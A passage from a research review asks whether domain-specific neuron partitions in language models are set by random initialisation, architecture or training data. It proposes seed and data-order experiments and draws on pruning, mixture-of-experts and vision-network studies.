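The growing stability in Zhang and colleagues' study is harder to reconcile with the falling reuse in Li and Subramani's. Part of the difference is that stability is measured between two moments in training, while reuse is measured across examples at one moment. A network with perfectly stable neurons could therefore have low reuse if each example needed different ones. A model may also treat all prompts alike early in training because it relies on word frequencies, then learn to process each example differently. But the timing does not fit this explanation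 well, because the statistical phase in Pythia ended after about 2 billion tokens, whereas reuse in OLMo-2-1B fell mostly after 76 billion. The models and their training text differ, so only measuring both in the same run could settle this.

None of the four studies repeats Han and colleagues' overlap map at successive checkpoints, and their evidence about domains at step 0 is mostly indirect. Ge and colleagues include step 0, but the features they find there respond to tokens rather than domains. Xu follows a few attention patterns, and Li and Subramani track whole components rather than neurons.

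Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they compared neuron sets in randomly initialised networks. For each test, they took the top 1% of neurons in each layer, then calculated the overlap between two tests' sets as a fraction of set size. The average overlap was about 0.01, as expected for two random sets, even when the tests were of the same kind. In the trained models, tests of the same kind shared clearly more neurons than tests of different kinds.

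The word-based explanation accounts for both this result and the overlap of 0.153 that Li and Li found at step 0, though the two seem to contradict each other. Li and Li's regular and irregular tasks replace the same determiners, whereas most of Zhang and colleagues' tests involve different words. Choosing the top neurons separately in each layer also prevents the uneven spread across layers from raising the overlap.

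The result is therefore evidence that neurons in untrained networks aren't generally grouped by function. It isn't conclusive, because the scores measure how informative a neuron's activation is, not its effect on an answer. The averages also cover so many pairs of tests that they could hide a few pairs with high overlap, such as two tests about the same ambiguous word.

A direct test would need more than one family of models. The public Pythia checkpoints start early enough, but the small Pythia models may never learn the physical tasks. OLMo models are better suited to the later stages, since Han and colleagues found the division into domains in a large member of that family. But the first public checkpoint for OLMo-1B comes after 2 billion tokens, by which time a Pythia model has finished its statistical phase. Following one partition from the random weights to its final form would require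 a model that can learn all four domains and has checkpoints from its first steps.

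## Separating the effects of architecture, starting weights and data

The architecture, the starting weights and the text act together in every training run, so even a complete record of one run would not show what determined the partition. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to change one, keep the others fixed and compare the resulting networks. The experimenter can compare the overlap pattern between any two networks that can do the same tasks, but can compare individual neurons only between networks with the same starting weights.

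### Why neuron numbers mean nothing across seeds

Suppose we renumber the neurons in an MLP. We reorder the rows of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way, and write the reordering as a matrix P. The block now adds

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁h + Pb₁) + b₂

to the residual stream. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, reordering before σ has the same effect as reordering after it. P and Pᵀ therefore cancel, and the block's output does not change. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096! equivalent numberings, a number with about 13,000 digits.

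The starting weights have the same symmetry. All neurons in a layer draw their weights from the same distribution, so renumbering the neurons in a draw gives an equally likely draw. Over many seeds, each neuron therefore has the same chance of ending up in a task's top-neuron set. If two runs with different seeds have *a* and *b* top neurons in a layer, they will share *ab*/4,096 of them on average, the same as if the neurons were picked at random.

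A comparison of seeds therefore cannot test claim (b), allocation by the draw. The expected number of shared neurons is still a useful check, because two runs that share clearly more than this probably had the same starting weights. Li and Li could apply this check to their two runs, whose seeds they were unable to confirm.

Researchers can also pair neurons from two networks by how similarly they respond to the same text. This shows whether neurons in one network have counterparts in the other, but it cannot test allocation, because the pairing already depends on what the neurons do. The text used for pairing should differ from the task prompts, or some of the agreement will come from the pairing itself.

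### The experiment

The table shows a minimal set of runs, starting from a reference run of Pythia-410M on the Pile, its usual English training text.

| Run | Architecture | Weight seed | Order of text | Content of text | What we can compare with run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pythia-410M | 1 | 1 | The Pile | – |
| 2 | Pythia-410M | 1 | 1 | The Pile | Pattern and neurons |
| 3 | Pythia-410M | 1 | 2 | The Pile | Pattern and neurons |
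| 4 | Pythia-410M | 2 | 1 | The Pile | Pattern only |
| 5 | Pythia-410M | 1 | 1 | Altered text | Pattern and neurons |
| 6 | MLP after attention | 1 | 1 | The Pile | Pattern and neurons |

Run 2 has exactly the same setup as run 1. Graphics processors can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so even identical runs may diverge. The difference between runs 1 and 2 gives the noise level for the other comparisons.

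Most architecture changes also change the number or size of the layers, so neurons no longer correspond between the two models. Run 6 avoids this problem by moving Pythia's MLP to run after attention instead of in parallel with it. Every weight matrix stays the same size, so both designs can use the same starting weights.

The change to the data in run 5 should target a suspected cause of specialisation. For example, removing computer code from the text would test whether the neurons for formal reasoning depend on it. A fresh sample of similar documents would test very little, because the network would learn much the same things from it.

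Changing one factor at a time can mislead if the factors interact. For example, text order might decide which neurons take on which tasks when one weight seed leaves the neurons evenly matched, but make no difference when another seed gives some of them a large advantage. A better design is to train a model on every combination of, say, four weight seeds and four text orders. The 16 runs form 120 pairs, of which 24 share their starting weights, 24 share their text order and 72 share neither.

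The early part of this experiment needs only 32,000 training steps (sixteen runs of 2,000 steps), less than a quarter of one full Pythia run. By step 2,000, the typical Pythia-410M run in Yao and colleagues' study had learned subject–verb agreement. Studying the reasoning domains would need larger models and much longer runs.

We can compare neurons between two runs with the same starting weights by calculating two averages. I₁ is the average overlap between the two runs' neuron sets for the same task, and I₂ is the average overlap between one run's set for a task and the other run's set for a task from a different domain. Some neurons affect the output on almost any prompt, which raises both averages. If I₁ is 0.50 and I₂ is 0.40, most of the agreement is not specific to the task. The difference, I₁ − I₂, measures how consistently the runs assign neurons to particular domains or tasks.

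| Comparison | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights, same text | Same overlap pattern | The pattern does not depend on the particular draw |
| Different weights, same text | Different pattern | The draw affects which tasks share neurons |
| Same weights, different order | Same neurons for each task | The starting weights largely decide the allocation |
| Same weights, different order | Same pattern, different neurons | The order affects the allocation but not the pattern |
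| Same weights, altered content | Pattern changes with the text | The pattern depends on what the network learns |
| Same weights, different architecture | Pattern changes | The architecture contributes to the pattern |

A pattern that persists across every change of architecture, starting weights or data might still come from the prompts, so training runs that vary these factors need the same controls as a measurement at step 0.

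Two runs with the same starting weights diverge only as they train, so an experimenter can test when the allocation of neurons to tasks becomes fixed. The experimenter trains one network to step 1,000, makes several copies and continues training each on the text in a different order. If these copies end with the same neurons for each task, but copies made at step 0 do not, the allocation became fixed during the first 1,000 steps.

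### Lottery tickets and weight rewinding

Research on pruning (deleting parts of a network) has also tested whether particular starting weights matter. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, summarises two results from 2019 that seem to disagree. Frankle and Carbin found small parts of networks that trained successfully when reset to their original starting weights, but did worse with new random weights. They called these parts winning lottery tickets because their success seems to come from a lucky draw of starting weights. Liu and colleagues found that pruned networks could do at least as well with new random weights as with the weights inherited from training.

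The type of pruning may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues used structured pruning, which removes whole units rather than individual connections. Removing whole neurons from a layer leaves an ordinary, narrower layer, and because of permutation symmetry, the surviving neurons' original positions do not matter. Removing individual connections leaves an irregular network, whose remaining weights may suit its particular arrangement of connections. But Liu and colleagues also tested winning tickets directly, and found that with the best learning rate, the original starting weights were no better than new random ones. The advantage of a winning ticket may therefore depend on how the network is trained.

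None of these results shows what the neurons do. Wang points out that a network with new starting weights may learn the same task through a different internal representation. To test allocation, researchers would have to keep the top neurons for several tasks, reset their weights, retrain the network and check whether each neuron specialises in the same task as before.

In a variant called weight rewinding, researchers reset the weights to their values at an early training step rather than at step 0. If this works with the weights from step 500 but not those from step 0, the network acquired something important in the first 500 steps. Copying a network at step 500 and training the copies on different text orders is a similar method, but it tests the partition better because pruning removes neurons that would otherwise have competed for the same tasks.

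### What repeated Pythia runs can show

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides nine of the ten seeds available for each of the smaller Pythia models. It adds 45 new models across five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from each network's internal vectors. The classifiers' scores followed similar paths in every seed, with most of the improvement between training steps 1,000 and 10,000. Each network had its own classifiers, so differences in neuron numbering between networks did not matter. But a classifier can use the whole vector, so its scores cannot show whether two tasks share neurons.

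Individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues compared seeds using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, agreement with the original seed peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. If a model chooses each of four answers equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two seeds give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

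The early peak in agreement, around step 1,000, may have occurred because the models relied on the same word statistics. It probably does not reflect a shared ability, since the models were only beginning to give non-random answers. Similarly, two seeds could have the same overlap pattern early in training because they have learned the same word pairs, then develop different patterns later.

Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes and unusual final accuracy. Anyone who maps neurons in these models should report each seed separately, because two abnormal runs can noticeably shift the average.

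The main limitation of the 45 runs is that each one changes both the starting weights and the text order. The training software shuffles the documents before it joins them into sequences, so a new random seed also changes which documents appear in the same sequence. If all the runs had the same overlap pattern, we could conclude that the pattern doesn't require particular starting weights or a particular text order. If the patterns differed, we would not know whether the weights or the order was responsible. All the runs also share one architecture and one body of text, so we cannot use them to separate the effects of those either.

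### How unequal starting weights produce specialisation

The theory of very small networks explains how the draw could decide the allocation. In the linear network of Jarvis and colleagues, described earlier, two neurons with imbalances λ₁ and λ₂ (squared output weight minus squared input weights) learn one relation of strength *s*. The neurons reduce a shared error, so a neuron that learns quickly leaves less for the other to learn. If ω₁ and ω₂ are their contributions to the answer, their equation for a single neuron becomes

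τ dω₁/dt = √(λ₁² + 4ω₁²) (s − ω₁ − ω₂)

and the same with the subscripts swapped, where τ sets the time scale.

Suppose both neurons start with input weights of zero, so that ω₁ = ω₂ = 0. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that ω₁/ω₂ = λ₁/λ₂ at every later moment. If their output weights start at 3 and 1, the imbalances are 9 and 1, so the threefold difference in starting weights becomes a ninefold difference in contribution, and the neurons end up with 90% and 10% of the relation.

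We can extend this example to two tasks. Suppose the answer to task 1 depends on one direction in the input, v₁, and the answer to task 2 depends equally strongly on a perpendicular direction, v₂. Both neurons again start with input weights of zero, but each now has one output weight per task, and the network trains on both tasks at once.

| | First start | Second start |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A's output weights for tasks 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
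| Neuron B's output weights for tasks 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.7 and −0.7 |
| Direction that A comes to detect | v₁ | v₁ + v₂ |
| Direction that B comes to detect | v₂ | v₁ − v₂ |
| Neurons used for task 1 | A | A and B equally |
| Neurons used for task 2 | B | A and B equally |

With the first set of starting weights, neuron A's input weights change only in response to errors on task 1, and neuron B's only in response to errors on task 2. With the second set, both neurons' input weights change in response to errors on both tasks. The output for task 1 is then the sum of the two neurons' outputs, which cancels v₂, and the output for task 2 is their difference, which cancels v₁. Both networks learn both tasks perfectly and compute the same function, but the tasks use separate neurons in the first network and share both neurons in the second. At step 0, every activation is zero in both networks,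 so attribution patching would find no difference between them.

This example shows that starting weights can determine whether unrelated tasks share neurons, but the result depends on the network being linear. One can rotate the neurons of a linear network without changing what it computes, so training does not favour separate neurons over mixed ones. In a real MLP, the nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately, so one arrangement may fit the tasks better than another.

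Jarvis and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks with two neurons on two tasks in sequence. The tasks shared input weights but had separate output weights. If only one neuron had learned the first task, the other was free for the second. Whether the network used the free neuron depended on the second task's starting output weights. Large, unequal starting weights could make the network reuse the first neuron, even when the tasks had little in common.

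The choice affects forgetting. When the network could use the free neuron, forgetting was worst for moderately similar tasks, because very different tasks used different neurons and very similar ones required little change. When the network reused its neurons, forgetting was worst for the least similar tasks. Pretraining normally mixes all kinds of text instead of presenting tasks in sequence. But the result suggests that putting all the computer code first, for example, could have a larger effect than reshuffling the documents.

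By choosing the starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues produced a network with ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero) that specialised, and one with an S-shaped activation function that didn't. These experiments also challenged an earlier view that the activation function decides whether neurons specialise, and that they do so with S-shaped functions but not with ReLU. The strongest influence on specialisation was how unequal the output weights were at the start.

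They found a related effect in a larger network that learned to describe images of simple shapes. Reducing the scale of the early layers' starting weights and increasing that of the last layer made the network's internal variables correspond more closely to separate properties of the image, while barely changing the reconstruction error. This supports the idea that how the starting weights are set also affects specialisation in networks with more than two neurons, though they tested only one kind of network on one set of images.

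### Changing the allocation without changing the function

A neuron's starting weights determine both what it initially detects and how fast it learns. Wang separated these effects using a property of ReLU networks. If we multiply a neuron's output weight by 10 and divide its input weights by 10, its contribution to the network stays the same, but its learning speed changes because training updates the two sets of weights separately.

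Wang trained eight neurons to learn a single feature. The neurons all started with the same input direction, which differed from the feature's, and the same contribution of one eighth. When all eight had the same balance between input and output weights, they learned equal shares of the feature. In the other condition, one neuron started with an output weight of about 5.7 and an input vector of length 0.022, while the other seven had these values reversed. The neuron with the large output weight learned the entire feature, and the contributions of the other seven fell to zero.

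The chosen neuron learns the feature because its short input vector turns easily and its large output weight makes the updates to that vector larger. It soon reduces the error so much that the other neurons stop turning before they reach the feature. Wang proves that this outcome is permanent if the imbalance is large enough and the initial direction is within 60° of the feature. Giving the favourable scales to a different neuron makes that neuron learn the feature instead. The network's initial function is the same whichever neuron is chosen, and so is its final function.

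This is very clear evidence that starting weights can cause an allocation, but it relies on extreme differences between neurons. In Pythia-410M, each MLP neuron has 1,024 input weights. If these are independent draws from a normal distribution, the sum of their squares typically differs from the average by about 4%. The neurons in a layer therefore start with almost the same scale and differ mainly in direction. Wang's experiments with two competing features show that scale can also change the allocation among neurons with different directions, but they do not show how often ordinary random draws would do so.

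Wang's proof requires each weight to move in proportion to its gradient. Pythia was trained with AdamW, which largely removes differences in gradient size, so the same imbalance could have a much weaker effect. Pythia also uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so rescaling its neurons in this way would change their contributions. Applying the method to a language model would therefore require either a ReLU model or a direct edit of the starting weights.

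One edit to the starting weights would swap the input weights of two neurons in the same layer but leave their output weights in place, since swapping both would only renumber the neurons. If the neurons exchange tasks after training, their input weights determined which neuron took which task. If each keeps its old task, the output weights were more important.

### When separate compartments acquire separate functions

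An architecture could also partition its neurons into structural modules, which are groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Functional modules are instead defined by the tasks they serve. An ordinary MLP has no structural modules, because all its neurons read the same vector and write to the same residual stream.

Dividing a network into modules does not guarantee that each module will specialise in a different function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) trained networks with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit was odd or even.

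The researchers varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. They measured structural modularity as

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which runs from 0, when the modules are fully connected to each other, to 0.5, when they are separate. Even with Q above 0.4, the modules specialised only weakly. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to a *p* of 1/9, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Specialisation became strong only when very few connections remained. Three ways of measuring it, including ablation, gave similar results.

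Specialisation also weakened when the two digits tended to be the same, because a module could then infer one from the other, and became stronger when the modules had fewer neurons. When both modules received both digits as input, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules divided the task between them when neither was large enough to recognise both digits alone.

Béna and Goodman's version with shared inputs is the closest to a transformer, where all the neurons in an MLP receive the same vector. Based on that version, layer width may be worth varying in the experiment too, since a narrow network might separate its tasks more than a wide one trained on the same text. However, they studied small recurrent networks, which process an input over several time steps, so the prediction may not hold for language models.

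Other work on small networks also suggests that separable tasks are not enough to produce specialisation. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* argues on theoretical grounds that a modular design does not guarantee specialised modules. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks with two groups of neurons, trained on a task that required two independent memories. The neurons kept responding to mixtures of both memories unless training penalised the groups for carrying the same information. With the penalty, the groups acquired different functions before their connections became more separate.

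*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) used competition instead of limiting the connections. The study divided layers of image classifiers into 4, 8 or 16 blocks of neurons, and for each image, only the block with the strongest response in a layer stayed active. Two additional training goals encouraged a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the blocks across images. Without the second goal, a block with a small initial advantage could receive more images, learn more from them and eventually be selected every time.

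The training goals for the blocks did not use the images' labels, but related classes still came to use the same blocks. In a set of 100 image classes, those from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

In a control, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the two goals but left all the blocks active during training. The blocks still specialised, but they depended on each other and worked poorly alone, so specialisation does not imply independence. The experiment, which was limited to image classifiers, shows that a rule applied during training can produce functional modules even when the network's connections do not separate them.

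### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models, such as Switch Transformer, are the nearest equivalent in language modelling. A router sends each token to one or a few of several separate MLPs, called experts. The architecture divides the network into experts but doesn't specify what each one does.

In standard models of this kind, the experts tend to specialise in types of words rather than subjects. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard model and a modified one with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Each model had 128 experts and used eight for each token. The modified model, EMO, had to choose the experts for all of a document's tokens from one shared pool. The researchers did not give it subject labels for the documents.

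EMO chooses the pool by averaging the router's probabilities over the document and keeping the experts with the highest averages. The following invented example uses a three-token document and a model with four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Standard choice | Choice within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
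| "liver" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| "enzyme" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 | | |

The pool contains experts 2 and 3, so "the" can no longer go to expert 1. In a legal document, the pool might be different and "the" would go to another expert. This makes it harder for an expert to specialise in one common word and easier for it to specialise in a subject. EMO's training varied the pool size at random between documents.

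Models with experts also need a training objective that spreads tokens across the experts, because otherwise a few experts would receive most of them. Applying this objective to a few documents at a time pushes each document's tokens towards different experts, which works against the purpose of the pool. Wang and colleagues avoided this conflict by balancing the tokens over many more documents.

When tokens were grouped by the experts they used, the standard model's groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics. The models also differed in how similar their average use of experts was across 24 subject areas. Most pairs of areas had a similarity above 0.6 in the standard model, while EMO's similarities were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers.

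The researchers removed experts to test whether the groups mattered for performance. For each subject in a test of general knowledge, they kept only the experts most relevant to it. The complete models were about equally accurate. With a quarter of the experts, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point and the standard model's by about 10. With an eighth, the drops were about 3 and 15 points.

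Both models had the same architecture and text, so neither alone determined what the experts specialised in. The difference in specialisation came from the rule for choosing experts during training. A factorial experiment on ordinary models should therefore also keep the training goals and optimiser fixed. This comparison did not vary the weight seed or text order separately, so it doesn't show what determines which expert specialises in which subject.

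It also doesn't show when the experts' roles become fixed. The neurons of OLMoE, another model of this kind, were already specialised by domain at its first public checkpoint, so some specialisation appears early. To test whether a later change was possible, Wang and colleagues trained a standard model for a trillion tokens and introduced the shared pools only in the final 50 billion.

| Experts kept | Accuracy with pools throughout | Accuracy with pools only at the end |
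|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

On the test of general knowledge, without further training on it, the late change reduced the loss of accuracy with 32 experts to 3.5 points, compared with about 10 in the standard model. Training with pools from the start reduced it further. A final stage about 5% as long as the main training can therefore make the experts considerably more separable by subject. This is evidence against a strict form of claim (c), in which early training permanently fixes the partition. The experts may have learned new functions in this stage, or the router may have learned to group experts whose functions hardly changed. Ablating the same experts before and after the final stage would help to distinguish these possibilities.

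## What a partition set by architecture would mean

EMO's experts separate by subject because of a rule in its training. Ordinary language models have no such rule, so the division that Han and colleagues found in them needs another explanation. Existing explanations differ on when the division should appear, so its timing matters. If a network already has the division at random initialisation, training did not have to produce it, and the resemblance to the human brain is less informative.

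### Why neurons might separate by domain

One explanation from neuroscience is that specialisation saves energy. Neural activity uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and a brain uses less if only a few of its neurons are active at a time. Giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to achieve this.

Han and colleagues point out that transformers are under no such pressure to save energy, because their training objective does not penalise active neurons. Their ablations show that the neurons specialise anyway, so specialisation does not require this pressure, although it may contribute in brains. Other penalties could have a similar effect in artificial networks. When Michaud and colleagues penalised the size of each neuron's weights, two unrelated skills separated more cleanly.

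Han and colleagues propose instead that separation stops tasks from interfering with each other. To predict one word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to follow the grammar, infer a suspect's motive and work out the path of a bullet. If the same neurons represent all of this, the signals can become hard to tell apart. Tasks can also interfere during training, when an update that improves one skill damages another.

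The effect on learning is easy to calculate for plain gradient descent. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks' losses with respect to the weights. A step that trains only on task 1, with learning rate η, changes the loss on task 2 by about

ΔL₂ ≈ −η g₁·g₂

Suppose there are two weights, with g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1). The dot product is −5, so the step on task 1 raises the loss on task 2 by 5η. If the tasks use different neurons, so that g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), the dot product is zero and task 2 is unaffected. If the dot product is positive, training on one task helps the other. Interference could therefore explain why unrelated tasks separate while related tasks share neurons.

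The division could also be an accident of early training. Which tasks share neurons might depend on a small random advantage, and later training might preserve that division even if another would have worked equally well. Finally, the architecture and the form of the prompts could produce the overlaps without learning, as repeated determiners seem to do in Li and Li's grammar tasks.

| Explanation | When the division appears | Across seeds | What should change it |
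|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding interference | It grows as the network learns several conflicting kinds of task | The same kinds of task separate | Removing one kind of text |
| Early accident | It forms early in training and then persists | Different tasks share neurons | A different seed or text order |
| Architecture and prompts | It exists at step 0 | The same tasks share neurons | Different prompts or layer wiring |

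The evidence on whether the partition is accidental is mixed. In Michaud and colleagues' small networks, two unrelated problems were much more entangled with some seeds than with others. But the tasks that overlapped most were largely the same across Han and colleagues' six large models. A purely accidental partition would not produce this similarity, although part of it could come from giving all the models the same prompts.

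Li and Li conclude that only a weak form of the accident explanation could still be true. In their runs, the overlap pattern was similar across seeds, while the neurons involved and the timing of the jumps varied. But permutation symmetry would make the neurons differ between seeds under any explanation, and the evidence about the pattern comes from only three pairs of tasks.

Li and Li have designed an experiment that would test the influence of prompts at step 0 more thoroughly. Its 22 tasks vary in five properties: the similarity of the sentence templates, the grammatical type of the answer, the distance between the related words, the answer vocabulary, and how the words are related in meaning. A regression would estimate how much each property contributes to the overlap. They have not run the experiment, but they could do so on their saved checkpoints without training another model.

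### Can interference be the origin?

Li and Li argue that interference "cannot be the origin" of the partition, mainly because of timing. The regular and irregular tasks already overlap in an untrained network, before it has learned anything that could interfere.

This is a good argument about the two grammar tasks, but Han and colleagues proposed interference to explain why different domains use different neurons. Finding that two variants of one task share neurons at step 0 does not show that grammar and physics use separate neurons.

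Low overlap between domains at step 0 would not show that the architecture sets the partition either. Two random sets of neurons hardly overlap, so unrelated tasks can look separate even in a network with no organisation. In the large trained models, tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce. The interference explanation therefore has to account for why overlap is so much lower between domains than within them, not why it is low in absolute terms.

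Li and Li's figures may show the start of this increase. The overlap between each pair of domains roughly tripled, and the number of neurons common to grammar, physics and social reasoning rose from 0 to 29. Interference should have reduced the overlap instead. However, the model had barely begun to learn the physical and social tasks, so there was little for grammar to interfere with, and the run is too short to test the explanation.

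Li and Li's other reason is that the tasks' gradients clearly conflicted in only one of their two runs. But we should expect little conflict between closely related tasks. At the second jump of the second run, the cosine similarity between the gradients rose from 0.319 to 0.622, and the overlap rose too. This fits the other half of the interference explanation, that tasks with compatible updates can share neurons.

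Even if architecture completely partitioned the neurons at step 0, interference could still maintain the division during training, because updates that mix the domains would damage skills the model already has. One could test this by making two copies of a model that has learned both programming and social reasoning, then continuing to train both, with all computer code removed from one copy's training text. If interference keeps the domains apart, more of the original programming neurons should gradually become involved in social tasks in the copy trained without code than in the other.

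Two less demanding tests could use data Li and Li already have. They recorded gradients for all 14 tasks, so they could check whether task pairs with conflicting gradients later lose more overlap than other pairs. They also suggest comparing the gradient supply of the three determiner tasks with how often each construction occurs in the training text. If the ratios match, word frequency could explain the adjective task's smaller supply without competition between tasks.

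### Selective units in untrained vision networks

Vision researchers have had a similar debate about neurons that respond mainly to faces. Monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face-selective areas, which suggests that experience is necessary. But people who have been blind since birth have areas selective for particular categories, including faces.

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for face-selective units in a randomly initialised AlexNet, an image classifier. They used greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for properties such as brightness, contrast and size. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the other images (p < 0.001).

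Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer met this condition. Chance alone would produce at most about 43 at this threshold. The units also preferred faces in new sets of images, and responded less when the parts of a face were scrambled. Under 0.05% of units in the first two layers were selective, compared with about 0.5% to 0.6% in the next three. The architecture therefore contributes to the result, because the selectivity depends on several layers of processing.

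Some units were selective for objects other than faces. In one sample, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns, but only 7 preferred hands. When Baek and colleagues tested 1,000 categories of photographs, they found selective units for 39 of them. Categories with simple, distinctive shapes tended to have more units. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* also reports units in a random AlexNet that are selective for objects such as beds and chairs. We would expect these results if the form of the inputs determines the pattern.

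Training then changed the pattern in ways that depended on the data. Baek and colleagues compared 4,267 face-selective units from untrained networks with those from networks trained on one of three image sets. Networks trained with almost no faces had 2,452 such units, which were less selective than those in the untrained networks. Networks trained with added face images had 3,585, which were more selective and better at detecting faces. In networks trained on the standard images, which include faces but have no "face" label, the units were less selective than in the untrained networks. An initial pattern therefore need not persist, even when the training data contain the relevant category.

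Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) reached a different conclusion about untrained networks. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, a conference abstract, they applied a localiser from human brain imaging to 35 models. All the pretrained models had robust category-selective units, but none of the untrained ones did.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define selectivity. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of face selectivity. One classified up to 20% of a trained network's units as face-selective, and the others at most 3%. From the middle layers onwards, the measures agreed less in an untrained network than in a trained one. The number of selective units at initialisation therefore depends especially heavily on the choice of measure.

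Selectivity is also a poor guide to function. Lado and Dobs ranked groups of units in a trained network by how much their removal harmed face recognition. The best of four selectivity measures had a correlation with this ranking of only 0.29 in absolute value. A random network has no learned ability to damage, so Baek and colleagues could test its face units only by training a separate classifier on their responses. That classifier did about as well with the face-selective units as with the whole layer, which shows that the units contain useful information but not that the network uses it.

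Evidence about function has to come from trained networks. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks trained to tell natural images apart without category labels. The networks developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and removing each group impaired recognition in a different way. The Kempner Institute's summary of this work, *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity*, suggests that the brain's selectivity may also come from general learning and varied visual input. These findings are compatible with weak selectivity in random networks, which learning could strengthen, weaken or replace.

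These studies are a useful precedent for language models, but their measures differ. Baek and colleagues selected units by their activation, whereas Li and Li's scores also include the effect on the output. In both cases, the inputs can create a pattern before learning, but neither study shows that the network is already organised by function.

### What a resemblance to the brain would show

Han and colleagues compare their finding to convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, which suggests that it is a good way to find things in the dark or in murky water. Similarly, if brains and language models both separate language, social reasoning, physical reasoning and formal reasoning, the division may be a general solution for intelligent systems.

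This argument works only for features that each system developed because they help. Bats and birds both inherited forelimbs from a common ancestor, so only their wings are evidence of convergence. In the same way, any grouping that already exists in random networks should not count as a solution found through learning.

In Han and colleagues' models, the average overlap was 9.9 percentage points higher within domains than between them. Suppose the same models with random weights had a difference of 5 points. Training might have added the other 4.9 points, or it might have erased the initial grouping and produced all 9.9. Only a series of checkpoints could show which happened. If the random models had no difference, the argument from convergence would be much stronger.

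Vision researchers already use randomly initialised networks as a baseline. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* explains that comparing untrained networks with different architectures shows what each architecture contributes before learning. In language models, a grouping that appeared in every architecture before training would probably come from the prompts, while one that appeared in only some would suggest that the architecture caused it.

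Results from such a baseline can depend on technical choices. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) examines how well networks predict activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In its planned main analysis, the untrained network did worse than the trained one at all four resolutions, with correlations 0.021 to 0.045 lower. As the title suggests, the comparison can come out differently if the activations are normalised differently.

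The choice of tasks is also a problem. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) argues that studies of the visual brain mostly use images from a few familiar categories, so their results leave open what the brain areas really respond to. Researchers then test artificial networks with the same categories, which tends to confirm the existing picture. Han and colleagues likewise chose tasks to represent four known brain networks, so their map could not reveal a domain that none of the 46 tasks covered. A broader sample of tasks, chosen without regard to brain networks, would be a better test.

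Models and brains are also less independent of each other than bats and whales are. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people write differently about objects, feelings and programs. A model could pick up some of the human division from these differences, even if that division is not the best way to organise an intelligent system.

A coarse resemblance can also hide large differences. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared how models' category-selective units and the corresponding brain areas responded to 515 images. The average responses of these areas had a median correlation of 0.71 between two people, but only 0.56 between a model and a brain. For detailed patterns of activity, the figures were 0.47 and 0.21. For example, the human face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the models' face units did not. A language model could separate the same four domains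 as the brain but organise the tasks within them quite differently.

The comparison between language models and the cortex would still have some value if random networks showed part of the pattern, because the cortex might also start with some structure that experience later refines, as Baek and colleagues suggest for faces. The shared principle would then be that layered networks with random connections respond in similar ways to similar inputs. This is a much weaker claim than the claim that intelligence requires separate modules.

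### Practical consequences

Han and colleagues suggest using overlap maps to predict which brain network a new task will engage. Suppose a new task shares many neurons with the buoyancy task. If the overlap comes from shared computation, it gives researchers a reasonable prediction to test in a brain scanner. But it may come from the prompts instead, perhaps only because both tasks have "float" and "sink" as their answers. Before using a map this way, researchers should apply the controls for words and layers described earlier, then test the neurons by ablation.

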